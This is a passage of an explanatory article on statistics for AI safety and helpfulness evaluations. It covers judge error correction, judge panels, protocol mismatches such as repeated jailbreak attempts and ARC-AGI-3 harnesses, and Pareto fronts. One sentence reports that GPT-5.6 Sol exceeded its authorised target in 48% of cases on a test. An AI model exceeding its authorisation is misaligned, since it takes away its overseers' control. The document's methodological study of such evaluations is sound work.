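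Using a judge can require an impractical number of human labels. With the judge in the example, estimating a rate of 0.5% with a standard error of 0.1 percentage points would require nearly 16,000 human-labelled safe responses, even with unlimited judge-graded test responses. Having people label about 5,000 test responses would give the same precision without a judge.

Lee and colleagues derive a condition for when the correction gives a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels directly on the test responses. If the judge is 99% accurate on both safe and unsafe responses, the correction is more precise only when the true violation rate is between about 1% and 99%. At 95% accuracy, the range is about 6% to 94%. Many published violation rates are below 1%, so human labels alone would often be more precise.

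Other methods combine the two sources more efficiently. *Prediction-powered inference* starts from the average of the human labels and uses the judge's grades to reduce its noise:

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on the test − judge's average on the calibration set)

In the PPI++ version, evaluators choose λ, the weight on the judge's scores, to minimise the variance of the estimate. If the judge is poor, λ approaches zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels, so the judge's errors don't grow as they do in the Rogan–Gladen formula. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found PPI++ more efficient than that formula.

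When the true rate is near 0%, however, even an efficient method gains little from the judge. Under a formula from Shen and colleagues, unlimited grades from the judge in the example would reduce the variance by at most 56% when the true rate is 3%, and by at most 23% when it is 0.5%. Their method limits the judge's error rates to ranges supported by the human labels. On a set of safety data, it reduced the mean squared error by about 9% compared with the best existing methods. The reduction was more than 30% when there were few labels and they also grouped responses by the judge's confidence.

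#### Sharing one calibration set between arms

Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen estimate stays unbiased when the violation rate differs between the test set and the calibration set, but prediction-powered inference becomes biased. With Rogan–Gladen, evaluators could therefore label one calibration set and reuse it for every new model, if the judge's error rates stay the same.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested how much depends on that condition. The study compared the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers, using Mistral Large as the judge. TPR − FPR was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's. A value of 0 would mean that the judge's verdicts carried no information.

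| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Uncorrected judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration set | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration sets | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration sets | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The uncorrected scores ranked the wrong model higher, and correcting them with a shared calibration set made the error much worse. The correction formula divides by TPR − FPR, so a small difference magnifies any mismatch between the judge's real error rates and the assumed ones. Using separate calibration sets removed the false confidence but gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overestimated the lead, and its interval excluded the true value.

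The shared calibration set also failed on mathematics questions, even though the judge was more accurate there and the difference in its error rates between the two models was not statistically significant. The models were almost equally accurate, but the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Fiedler found similar patterns of varying severity in other subjects. An evaluator therefore needs some human labels for each model's answers before comparing models with similar scores.

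Safety tests with scores near 100% allow a simpler use of those labels. People can read every flagged response, which removes each arm's false positives without a formula, and then read a random sample of the unflagged responses to look for missed violations. On Anthropic's harder test, Claude Opus 4.6 produced roughly 570 flags in 70,000 responses. If reviewers also read 3,000 unflagged responses and found no violations, they could conclude that missed violations add at most about 0.1 points to the rate. In the running example, people could grade all 400 responses to harmful requests.

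### Whether several judges help

Evaluators often let several judges vote, hoping that the majority will correct individual mistakes. If three independent judges each catch 80% of violations and wrongly flag 1% of safe responses, their majority vote would catch 90% of violations and wrongly flag 0.03% of safe responses. A true violation rate of 0.5% would then be measured as 0.48%, compared with 1.4% for a single judge. If all three judges made the same mistakes, voting would not correct any of them.

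Real judges fall between these extremes. Statisticians summarise the overlap with an *effective number* of judges, which for *k* judges with an average correlation of ρ between their errors is

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 2.6. On the main test, the panel was 72.0% accurate and its best member 71.8%. On two other tests, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. The judges had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, on items chosen partly because people disagreed about them, so judges may do better on clear safety violations.

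*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested judges that choose between two responses. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the errors of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had a correlation of 0.60 even though the models come from different companies, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was 68% accurate, slightly below their average individual accuracy of 71%. A mixture of six leading models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.1 independent judges and reached 71% accuracy. With only 300 pairs, these differences in accuracy could be due to chance.

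*SynthAVE* (2026) checked labels for online products with a panel of 21 model and prompt combinations. The panel was equivalent to only 2.6 independent judges, but it still outperformed every individual judge. This effective number of judges measures how much averaging reduces noise in the error rate, and it doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be. Evaluators therefore have to check whether a panel outperforms its best member on human-labelled responses from their own test.

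Evaluators shouldn't count each judge's vote as a separate observation. Votes on the same response form a cluster, like repeated answers to the same prompt. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 response pairs and tested whether ten judges significantly preferred the better responses. On one type of task, treating all 1,000 votes as independent produced a significant result in 79% of samples, compared with 52% when each pair counted once.

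Evaluators can use disagreements among a panel of judges to decide which responses people should read first. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. When all nine of Kohli's judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9% of the time. Schwinn and colleagues also found harmful requests where safety judges agreed with each other almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels.

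## Comparing systems that were tested under different protocols

Two scores can be impossible to compare even when the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose one developer sends each harmful request to its model once, while another sends each request ten times and counts a violation if any of the ten responses is unsafe. The gap between their violation rates doesn't show which model is safer.

### What a comparison of scores assumes

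Researchers who test models against deliberate attacks usually report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests on which the attack made the model comply. Chouldechova and colleagues ask when two such rates can support a claim that one system is safer than another. Their argument applies equally to violation rates and helpfulness scores:

1. The claim is about more than the responses in the test. It concerns how the systems would respond to other requests of the same kind.
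2. Each reported rate is therefore an estimate of an *estimand*, the exact quantity in the world that the researchers want to know, and the claim compares the two estimands.
3. The estimands must be quantities that make sense to compare. If they aren't, comparing estimates of them makes no sense either.
4. Each rate must be a valid measurement of its own estimand.

A clinical trial illustrates why the estimands must match. Suppose researchers measured survival after two years for a new drug but after three years for the standard treatment. Readers would dismiss the comparison because survival can only fall with time, so the mismatch favours the new drug. If 40% of patients on the standard treatment are alive after three years, and patients die at a constant rate, then 54% were alive after two. A new drug with no advantage would therefore appear to be 14 percentage points better. Enrolling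 more patients would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the bias.

To define what a safety score estimates, researchers have to specify what counts as a violation, which population of requests they care about, how the system is set up, and how they combine several responses to one request. Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define attack success ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their released code.

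A rate can also fail to measure a sensible estimand. One published test used 160 requests that were supposed to break AI companies' usage policies. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten about political activities and concluded that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one, be borderline for seven and be acceptable for two. Compliance with borderline or acceptable requests is poor evidence that a model is unsafe. The measurement is also invalid if the judge errs more often on one system than on another.

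Chouldechova and colleagues treat comparable estimands as necessary, which is slightly too strict. If more patients survived three years on a new drug than survived two years on the standard one, the mismatch would work against the new drug and make its advantage more convincing. An author can therefore sometimes defend a mismatched comparison by showing that the bias runs against the conclusion.

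### How the counting rule changes a rate

The main example in the paper is a published comparison of two methods for getting harmful responses from Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta. The newer method had a success rate of 0.89 and the older one 0.31, so the researchers who developed the newer one concluded that it was more effective. But they generated only one response to each request with the older method. With the newer one, they generated 392, used a scoring model to pick the most promising, and had the judge evaluate only that one. The 0.89 therefore roughly estimates how often at least one of 392 tries succeeds, and the 0.31 how often a single try does.

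If every try has the same chance *p* of success and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in *K* tries is

1 − (1 − *p*)*ᴷ*

For *p* = 0.01 and *K* = 392, this is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

| Chance of success on one try | At least one success in 10 tries | In 49 tries | In 392 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.8% | 32% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 39% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | nearly 100% |

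A method with a 0.56% chance of success on each try would succeed on about 89% of requests within 392 tries, if that chance was the same for every request. A method that always succeeded on 89% of requests and never on the rest would get the same score. The published figures therefore can't be used to tell which method works better on a single try.

The result also depends on how the chance of failure varies between requests. Suppose one system always fails on 20% of requests and never on the others, while another has a 20% chance of failing on each request. Both have a violation rate of 20% with one try per request. With 49 tries per request, the first still has a rate of 20%, but the second has a rate of almost 100%.

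Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this when they repeated part of the Llama experiment with 49 responses per request at each of 49 sampling settings. The success rate on one try stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures (temperature controls how random the responses are). The rate of at least one success in 49 tries rose with temperature, because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

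Repeated tries can also make a sophisticated method look better than it is. One study tried each of 17 attack methods about 50 times per request but tried the unmodified requests only once. For Llama 2 7B Chat, it reported a success rate of 0.31 for the unmodified requests and 0.88 for the best attack. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the unmodified requests 50 times at a high temperature, the rate was 0.83. They used a somewhat different judge, so the remaining gap of 0.05 isn't reliable, but repetition accounts for much of the original gap of 0.57.

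The same problem could affect the running example. Suppose B's six violations in 200 requests came from an older paper that gave B three tries at each request and counted any unsafe response. If we take the 3% as exact, B's violation rate on a single try could be anywhere from 1%, if all requests were equally likely to go wrong, to 3%, if the same six requests failed every time. A's single-try rate of 0.5% would then be 0.5 to 2.5 points lower than B's. The older paper's verdicts on individual responses could narrow that range, though its total can't.

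Counting a violation in any of many tries as a failure suits a test of whether a persistent attacker will eventually succeed, while scoring a single try is closer to what an ordinary user experiences. Extra tries lower a safety score if any violation counts, but they raise a helpfulness score if any good answer counts. If researchers save the verdict on every response, they can later recalculate either score under a different rule.

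Rerunning only the tests that went poorly also inflates a score. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues report results on ARC-AGI-3, a capability test made of puzzle games whose rules the model has to work out. They first ran the games with Claude Opus 4.8, then used Claude Fable 5 to rerun every game that scored below 80, and kept the higher score. They disclose this rule, but their 99% comes from two models and includes second attempts at low-scoring games, so it isn't comparable with a score from one model's single run.

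### Other differences between protocols

A cautious system prompt usually raises the safety score and increases over-refusal, as it did for Claude Fable 5.1 on Anthropic's consumer site. If researchers use such a prompt only when testing the new method, they will attribute the prompt's effects on safety and helpfulness to the method. They can't remove these effects afterwards because they don't know what the model would have written without the prompt, so they have to run the test again.

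The effect of the reasoning mode, which controls how much a model works through a problem before it answers, is harder to predict. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of a small open model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. However, the unedited model had run in a "thinking" mode in which it repeated itself until it reached the length limit on 93% of the problems. With that mode off, as it is by default, the unedited model scored between 44% and 52%, so the edit had no clear advantage over changing the setting. A difference in reasoning mode therefore also requires a new run.

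A limit on output length tends to lower helpfulness by cutting answers short, and it can raise the safety score if it removes the harmful part of a response. Length may also affect the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a finding that measured attack success falls as models write more, and suggest that the judge's errors vary with length. If one system had a higher limit, researchers can cut its saved responses to the lower limit and grade them again, but they can't recover text that the other system never produced.

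Researchers often put more effort into tuning their own method than the baseline, which favours the new method. Suppose they try 20 versions of a method, each with a true safety score of 97%, and test each on 200 requests. If the results vary independently, the best version will have about two violations on average, for an apparent score of 99%. Testing the chosen version on fresh requests removes this inflation but doesn't compensate for a poorly tuned baseline, which needs the same number of attempts at improvement.

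Changing the test set can bias a score in either direction. According to Zeng and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games and 13.33% on its public ones. If two systems were tested on different sets that share enough prompts, researchers can recalculate both scores on the shared prompts. Otherwise, they need to run both systems on the same set.

A new version of the judge can also raise or lower scores, but this difference is the easiest to fix because researchers only need to grade the saved responses of both arms with the same version.

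A baseline number copied from an older paper may reflect all these differences at once, so the direction of the overall bias is usually unknown. Better record-keeping would help. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their paper because the logged data wasn't detailed enough.

The most misleading protocol difference in a joint result is a safety filter that is on for the safety test and off for the helpfulness test. Suppose method A is method B plus a filter that blocks suspicious requests and responses. B scores 97% for safety and 84% for helpfulness, while A scores 99.5% and 78% with the filter on. If the researchers switch the filter off for the helpfulness test, A also scores 84% there. The paper would then report 99.5% and 84% for A, which looks like a Pareto improvement over B, even though no single configuration of A achieves both scores.

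If the helpfulness test was run without the filter, researchers can often correct the score by running the filter on the saved prompts and responses and counting every blocked answer as unhelpful. This won't work if the filter would have changed the course of a conversation.

Even a comparison of safety scores alone is unclear if an author specifies the safeguards for only one system. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" exceeded its authorised target in 48% of cases in a new test, compared with 0% for GPT-6 Astra. It's unclear from this sentence whether Astra's safeguards were off too. If they were on, they may account for part of the improvement.

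### A reversal on ARC-AGI-3

A difference in protocol can change which system comes first. ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, runs models with two kinds of *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, describes both. The standard harness is a minimal interface, identical for every provider, and a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The second harness, the provider adapter, uses features designed by the model's developer, such as preserving hidden reasoning between requests and condensing long conversations.

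*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter and 70.3% with the standard harness. Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than Astra on the standard harness, with 79% in Mowshowitz's November review, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), and 81.2% in Faisal's report of results released in December.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference, in points |
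|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% or 81.2% | 97.7% | 18.7 or 16.5 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 |

The 97.7% for Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists one score per model. For the other two models in the table, that score is the adapter score, so the 97.7% is probably an adapter score too.

Astra's lead of about 2 points with the adapter is much less convincing than Fable's lead of 9 to 11 points on the standard harness. With the adapter, all three models are close to the maximum. The earlier GPT-6 Astra scored from 96.7% to 99.9% with the adapter, depending on its reasoning effort, so that setting could account for a 2-point lead. A reader who compared Astra's adapter score with Fable's standard score would see a lead of about 20 points, which appears on neither harness.

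TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that when GPT-6 Astra came out in September, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% using the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% using the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a large improvement over Sol, but one of 55 points instead of 92.

Protocol settings can also interact, so researchers can't estimate the effect of each setting separately and add up the corrections. On the standard harness, ARC Prize measured scores for GPT-6 Astra between 17.5% and 62.7% depending on reasoning effort, but with the adapter the range was only about 3 points. More effort didn't always raise the score on the standard harness, where the model scored 35.2% with no reasoning and 17.5% with low effort.

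### Whether each system deserves its best setup

A developer may object that a common protocol is unfair to a system designed to work differently. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) makes this case. In the official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its reasoning after every action. The model did much better in OpenAI's own setup, which retained the reasoning and condensed old context. According to The Decoder, OpenAI argued that every benchmark tests the technical setup as well as the model, and ARC Prize replied that a standard setup keeps comparisons fair.

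OpenAI is right that a common setup isn't necessarily neutral, because it can suit one model better than another. But the best-setup comparison measures how well each product performs when its developer chooses the settings, which may be what a customer choosing between products cares about most. A researcher who wants to know whether a new training method caused an improvement needs to use the same setup for both arms. ARC Prize now reports results from the two harnesses separately because they measure different things.

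"Best setup" is also ambiguous for a joint result, because the settings that maximise safety, such as a strict filter and a cautious system prompt, rarely maximise helpfulness. Each developer may choose its own settings but has to use the same ones for both tests.

A system's best setup may not be the relevant one for safety, because someone who wants harmful help can choose the route with the weakest safeguards, such as the bare model that programmers access directly. A developer that offers several routes should report safety and helpfulness scores for each.

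### Repairing or withdrawing the comparison

The most reliable remedy is to rerun every system under one protocol, fixed before anyone sees the results. Researchers should use the same requests, number of tries, judge and counting rule, and tune each system equally. This takes more work than copying a baseline from an older paper, but it removes the need to guess the size of each bias.

If there is no single right protocol, researchers can run every system under every protocol. If one system leads under all of them, researchers can claim that its lead doesn't depend on the choice among them. If the order reverses, as on ARC-AGI-3, they should report the results under each protocol and explain which protocol is closest to the intended use.

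When some old systems are no longer available, researchers can use a *bridging run* to estimate their scores under the new protocol. They take a system with a score under the old protocol, run it under the new one and use the difference to adjust the unavailable systems' old scores. Suppose system B scored 97.0% under the old protocol and scores 98.5% under the new one. A retired system C that also scored 97.0% under the old protocol would then get an estimated 98.5% under the new one.

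The adjustment assumes that the change of protocol affects B and C equally. This can be false, as on ARC-AGI-3, where the adapter added 48 points to Gemini 4 Argon's score but less than 20 to Fable 5.2's. Adding GPT-6.2 Astra's gain of 29.7 points to Fable's standard score would predict a score above 100%. Researchers should therefore estimate the adjustment from several systems that were tested under both protocols and resemble the ones with missing scores. They should avoid adjusting scores if the differences between protocols are inconsistent across those systems.

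A bridging run also adds noise. If every run uses a separate sample of 200 requests, comparing A's 99.5% directly with C's old 97.0% has a standard error of about 1.3 points. After the adjustment, the standard error rises to about 2.0 points, because B's two scores are uncertain too. Using the same requests in every run would usually reduce it. Comparing A with B requires no adjustment, since B already has a score under A's protocol from the bridging run.

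Sometimes none of this is possible, for instance because the old model is no longer available and nobody saved its responses. If the direction of the bias is also unknown, the author should withdraw the comparison. The two results can still appear in separate tables, each with its own protocol and without a ranking. A single confirmed violation also still proves that a system can fail in that way, whatever the protocol.

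## Pareto fronts and hypervolume when one axis is saturated

Running two systems under one protocol makes their scores comparable, but one system may score higher on safety and the other on helpfulness. One system *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Neither arm of the running example dominates the other, because A is safer (99.5% against 97.0%) and B is more helpful (84.0% against 78.0%). The *Pareto front* of a group of results contains every result that no other result dominates, so A and B are both on it.

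Being on the Pareto front is a weak distinction. Even a program that refuses every request is on it, since no other system in the example reaches 100% safety.

A system on the front can also be worse than a mixture of other systems. Suppose a third system scores 98.0% for safety and 81.0% for helpfulness. Neither A nor B dominates it, but a developer could send a random 40% of requests to A and the rest to B, which would average 98.0% for safety and 81.6% for helpfulness. The third system therefore adds nothing for ordinary users, although it has some value against attackers, who could resend a harmful request to the mixture until it reached B.

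### One point or a whole front

A's pair of scores is an *operating point*, the result of one system at one setting. Most methods have a setting that trades safety against helpfulness, such as the wording of a system prompt, the threshold of a filter or the weight on safety during training. Researchers can vary that setting, test each version and plot the scores. The versions that no other version dominates form the method's own front.

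Whether A offers a better trade-off than B depends on these fronts, but the running example has no row for a more cautious B. Suppose a strict system prompt raises B's safety score to 99.5%. The table gives two invented outcomes for its helpfulness.

| System | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99.5% | 78.0% | |
| B | 97.0% | 84.0% | neither dominates |
| B with a stern prompt, first possibility | 99.5% | 81.0% | dominates A |
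| B with a stern prompt, second possibility | 99.5% | 73.0% | A dominates it |

In the first case, A is a worse way of making B cautious than one paragraph of instructions. In the second, A is an improvement, at least at that level of safety. Readers can't tell the two cases apart from the published scores for A and B. A prompt can easily have an effect this large on safety, as the one on Anthropic's consumer site did for Claude Fable 5.1.

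Authors sometimes compare a new method with an easier alternative, such as refusing requests at random. This is a poor substitute for a traced front when the baseline is nearly saturated, because almost any filter would do better than random refusal. To raise B's safety score from 97.0% to 99.5% by refusing at random, a developer would have to refuse five out of every six requests, which would cut helpfulness to 14%.

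Two fronts can also cross. If a more permissive version of A reached B's 97.0% safety with only 82% helpfulness, B would be the better choice at that level, but A might still be better at 99.5%. An author would then have to say which safety levels the new method helps at.

Tracing a front takes a lot of compute if every point requires training another model. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, instead train one small reward model that takes the user's preference weights for helpfulness and harmlessness as input and steers a larger, unchanged language model as it writes. Changing the preference weights produces a new operating point without more training, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters can steer a language model with 65 billion. Because all the points share one reward model, an unusually good or bad training run would shift the whole front. Retraining the reward model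 would reveal this, but testing more preference weights would not.

### How saturation distorts a front

When every safety score is close to 100%, tiny differences in safety determine which systems are on the Pareto front. On Anthropic's harder test, Claude Opus 4.6 made about one-twentieth as many needless refusals as Opus 4.5, but it doesn't dominate Opus 4.5 because its safety score was 0.10 points lower. Anthropic did not consider that difference meaningful.

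An evaluator can avoid this by choosing a margin in advance and treating smaller differences as ties. With a margin of 0.2 points on safety, Opus 4.6 would dominate Opus 4.5. But small losses can add up. If ten successive models each lose 0.1 points, each one ties with its predecessor, but the last scores one point lower on safety than the model before the first loss. The evaluator should also compare each new model with a fixed older one.

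Noise can also hide real dominance. Suppose two systems have the same true safety rate of 99.5% on harmful requests, but one is so much more helpful that any test would detect the difference, so it dominates the other. If we test each on 200 harmful requests, the more helpful system will record more violations in about 35% of tests, and the results will then look like a trade-off between safety and helpfulness.

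The simplest way to show this uncertainty is to draw a rectangle around each point, using the confidence intervals for its two scores as the sides. With 95% Wilson intervals, A's rectangle runs from 97.2% to 99.9% for safety and from 71.8% to 83.2% for helpfulness. B's runs from 93.6% to 98.6% for safety and from 78.3% to 88.4% for helpfulness. Each interval can miss its true score independently, so a rectangle contains both true scores only about 90% of the time. Using 97.5% intervals would raise this to about 95%.

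The two arms may still differ even though their rectangles overlap. The two scores come from separate requests, so an evaluator can multiply the earlier Bayesian probabilities that A is safer (97%) and that it is less helpful (94%). The probability that neither arm truly dominates is about 91%, compared with 6% that A dominates and 3% that B does. A trade-off is therefore by far the most likely explanation, even though neither difference is statistically significant.

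The choice of axis ranges can make the same result look very different. If the safety axis runs from 96% to 100% and the helpfulness axis from 0% to 100%, A's 2.5-point lead in safety takes up more than 60% of its axis, while B's 6-point lead in helpfulness takes up 6%. A reader glancing at this chart would think A is far safer and almost as helpful. Authors often have to truncate the safety axis to make the points distinguishable, but they can truncate both axes and draw the uncertainty regions, which stretch along with the differences. They can also plot the violation rate on a logarithmic scale, which shows A's rate as one-sixth of B's. A system with no violations can't be placed on that scale, so the author would have to plot the upper limit of its violation rate instead.

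### Why a front picked from noisy results looks too good

Keeping the best of many settings inflates a front just as it inflates a single score. Suppose 20 settings of a method are equally safe, as in the earlier tuning example, and equally helpful, with true scores of 97% and 84%. If each setting is tested on 200 safety requests and 200 helpfulness requests, about three of the 20 will form the observed front. The safest will score about 99% for safety and the most helpful about 89% for helpfulness. The chart will show a trade-off curve even though all 20 settings share one true point, and the curve will lie beyond that point.

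A rival method with the same true scores would usually seem worse if the researchers tested it at only one setting. Saturation adds to the problem in one respect, because the entire apparent gain on the safety axis comes from about four violations that by chance did not occur.

*Parallel Bayesian Optimization of Multiple Noisy Objectives with Expected Hypervolume Improvement* (Daulton, Balandat and Bakshy, 2021) shows that noise in the observed front can also cause software to choose poor settings to test next. The paper's test was an artificial problem with two objectives, with added noise whose standard deviation was 5% of each objective's range. A standard method that treated the observed front as the true one used its remaining tests to try to improve on lucky results, and the settings it found were clumped together. The paper's own method averages over many fronts that are compatible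 with the data, and it found a well-spread front despite the noise.

An evaluator can resample the responses at each setting many times, recompute the Pareto front each time and report how often each setting is on it. A setting that appears in 95% of the resampled fronts deserves more confidence than one that appears in 40%. Resampling doesn't remove the selection effect from the scores, though, so the evaluator still has to test the chosen settings on fresh requests.

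### Hypervolume and its reference point

It is hard to compare two fronts by eye if they cross or contain many points. Researchers often reduce each front to its *hypervolume*, which Guerreiro, Fonseca and Paquete (2020), in *The Hypervolume Indicator*, define as the size of the region that a set of points dominates, up to a chosen *reference point*. With two scores it is an area. A single point with safety score *s* and helpfulness score *h* dominates a rectangle, so from the reference point (*r*ₛ, *r*ₕ) its hypervolume is

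(*s* − *r*ₛ) × (*h* − *r*ₕ)

The hypervolume of several points is the total area their rectangles cover, counting any overlap once. A point that scores below the reference on either axis adds nothing.

| Reference point (safety, helpfulness) | Hypervolume of A | Hypervolume of B | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 0% | 0.776 | 0.815 | B |
| 64.5%, 0% | 0.273 | 0.273 | tie |
| 95%, 70% | 0.0036 | 0.0028 | A |
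| 98%, 0% | 0.0117 | 0 | A |

With the reference point at (0%, 0%), B has the larger hypervolume, because A's extra 2.5 points of safety are a smaller proportional gain than B's extra 6 points of helpfulness. With the reference point at (95%, 70%), A has the larger hypervolume, because its safety side is more than twice as long as B's (4.5 points against 2), which outweighs B's advantage in helpfulness (14 points against 8). Authors can therefore choose a reference point that ranks their preferred option first.

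Changing the reference point can also reverse the ranking of whole fronts. *Dominance Move* (Li and Yao, 2017) gives an example with two sets of points on a problem where lower scores are better, so the reference point lies above the scores. With the reference point at (11, 9), the first set has a hypervolume of 44 and the second has 40. With it at (10, 11), the first has 48 and the second has 49.

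If one set strictly dominates another, it always has the larger hypervolume, provided the reference point is fixed and doesn't cut off the relevant points. Guerreiro and colleagues list this as one of hypervolume's main theoretical advantages, but in this case dominance already shows which set is better. When neither set dominates, which one has the larger hypervolume depends partly on the reference point.

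Changing the units doesn't affect the ranking as long as the reference point changes with them. Switching from fractions to percentages, for example, multiplies both areas in the running example by 10,000. But switching to a logarithmic scale can reverse the ranking. If the safety axis shows how many powers of ten the violation rate lies below 100%, and both axes start at zero, A's hypervolume is 1.79 and B's is 1.28. A is now clearly ahead, although it was behind on the ordinary scale with the same reference point.

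A reference point close to the scores also magnifies noise. With the reference point at (95%, 70%), two more violations by A would reduce its safety score to 98.5% and its hypervolume to 0.0028, the same hypervolume as B's. With the reference point at (0%, 0%), the same two violations would lower A's hypervolume by only 1%. Percentage gains also depend heavily on the reference point. Adding A to a front that contains only B raises the hypervolume by 2% from (0%, 0%) and by 71% from (95%, 70%).

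The number of settings also affects the hypervolume, because adding a point can never reduce it and often increases it. A method tested at ten settings has an advantage over one tested at three even without noise, and noise increases that advantage. For the 20 identical settings above, the observed hypervolume from (0%, 0%) would average about 0.88 when the true value is 0.815, an overestimate larger than the gap between A and B.

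The most defensible reference point for hypervolume is the worst pair of scores that the intended users would accept, fixed before anyone sees the results. A deployer who would reject any system below 95% safety or 70% helpfulness has good reason to use those two scores. Other deployers may have different minimums, so a paper that reports hypervolume also has to report the individual points.

Li and Yao propose a measure that needs no reference point, the *dominance move*. It is the smallest total distance by which the points of one set would have to improve for that set to match or beat every point of the other. In the running example, B would need 2.5 more points of safety to match or beat A on both scores, and A would need 6 more points of helpfulness to match or beat B, so B is closer by this measure. But adding distances on different axes treats one point of safety as worth one point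 of helpfulness, which is the same kind of value judgement an author makes with a weighted sum.

### An experiment in which training moved models along one line

In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) tested many training procedures on the same models and compared all the results on two separate scores. The models acted as agents, which means they carried out tasks with software tools. The tasks came from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which another language model simulates the tools.

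Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. One is to increase a patient's dose of a diabetes drug, with no amount specified. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and changed the patient's record, which earned 3 out of 3 for helpfulness but 1 for safety. A flat refusal usually earns 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness. An agent can score 3 on both by using its tools to find a safe approach before it acts.

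Under the benchmark's original instructions for grading helpfulness, the score in effect measured whether the agent had completed the task safely. A cautious agent would have received credit for safety on both axes, so a trade-off could have looked like an improvement on both. Plaut deleted every reference to safety from these instructions and left the safety grader unchanged. After this change, the two scores were almost uncorrelated in the training data (R² = 0.01).

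Plaut trained four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4) with direct preference optimization (DPO), which shows a model pairs of outputs and makes it more likely to produce the better one. Plaut trained each model in five ways: on safety, on helpfulness, on safety and then helpfulness, on helpfulness and then safety, and on the average of both scores. Each kind of training was run at two strengths and with three random splits of the tasks into 72 for training and 72 for testing.

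Two language models, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-5 mini, served as graders. If a model had learned from one grader's scores, the other graded it on the test tasks, so it couldn't gain merely by learning its test grader's quirks.

The results for Phi 4 at the greater strength, averaged over both graders, show the typical pattern.

| Training of Phi 4 | Helpfulness (0 to 3) | Safety (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---|
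| None (source model) | 2.44 | 1.54 |
| Helpfulness only | 2.55 | 1.55 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.02 | 2.40 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 1.98 | 2.39 |
| Both at once | 1.90 | 2.28 |
| Safety only | 1.66 | 2.66 |

Across all four models, Plaut plotted each trained model's change in safety against its change in helpfulness. The changes fell close to a single descending line (R² = 0.77), so a larger gain in safety generally came with a larger loss of helpfulness. Training on both scores at once produced another point near the same line. A paper that compared only one of these procedures with the source model could have presented it as a new method with a distinctive balance between safety and helpfulness. On one chart, the procedures look more like different settings of one method.

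The study's main finding, that safety training persists, is consistent with this. After a second round of training on helpfulness, safety-trained models kept on average 84% of their safety advantage over models trained only on helpfulness, but they remained much less helpful.

Plaut reports no clear Pareto improvements, but some small ones appear when the published scores are averaged over the two graders. Five of the eight results for helpfulness-only training are then slightly better than the source model on both scores, so those five models dominate their sources by the strict definition. The largest of these gains, for NeMo, is 0.13 points in helpfulness and 0.16 in safety. But the safety gains appear only in the runs that Qwen 3 32B graded. In the runs that GPT-5 mini graded, safety stayed the same or fell in all five cases. The two groups of runs also used different training data, so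 the graders may not be the only cause of the difference. Either way, such small and inconsistent gains are weak evidence of a real improvement.

The Phi 4 results also show why one grader isn't enough. When GPT-5 mini was the grader, one version, trained on helpfulness and then safety at the lower strength, beat the model it was trained from on both scores. Safety rose from 1.30 to 2.02 and helpfulness from 2.20 to 2.30. In the runs that Qwen 3 32B graded, the same procedure reduced helpfulness from 2.67 to 1.81. Someone with only the GPT-5 mini result could have claimed a substantial Pareto improvement.

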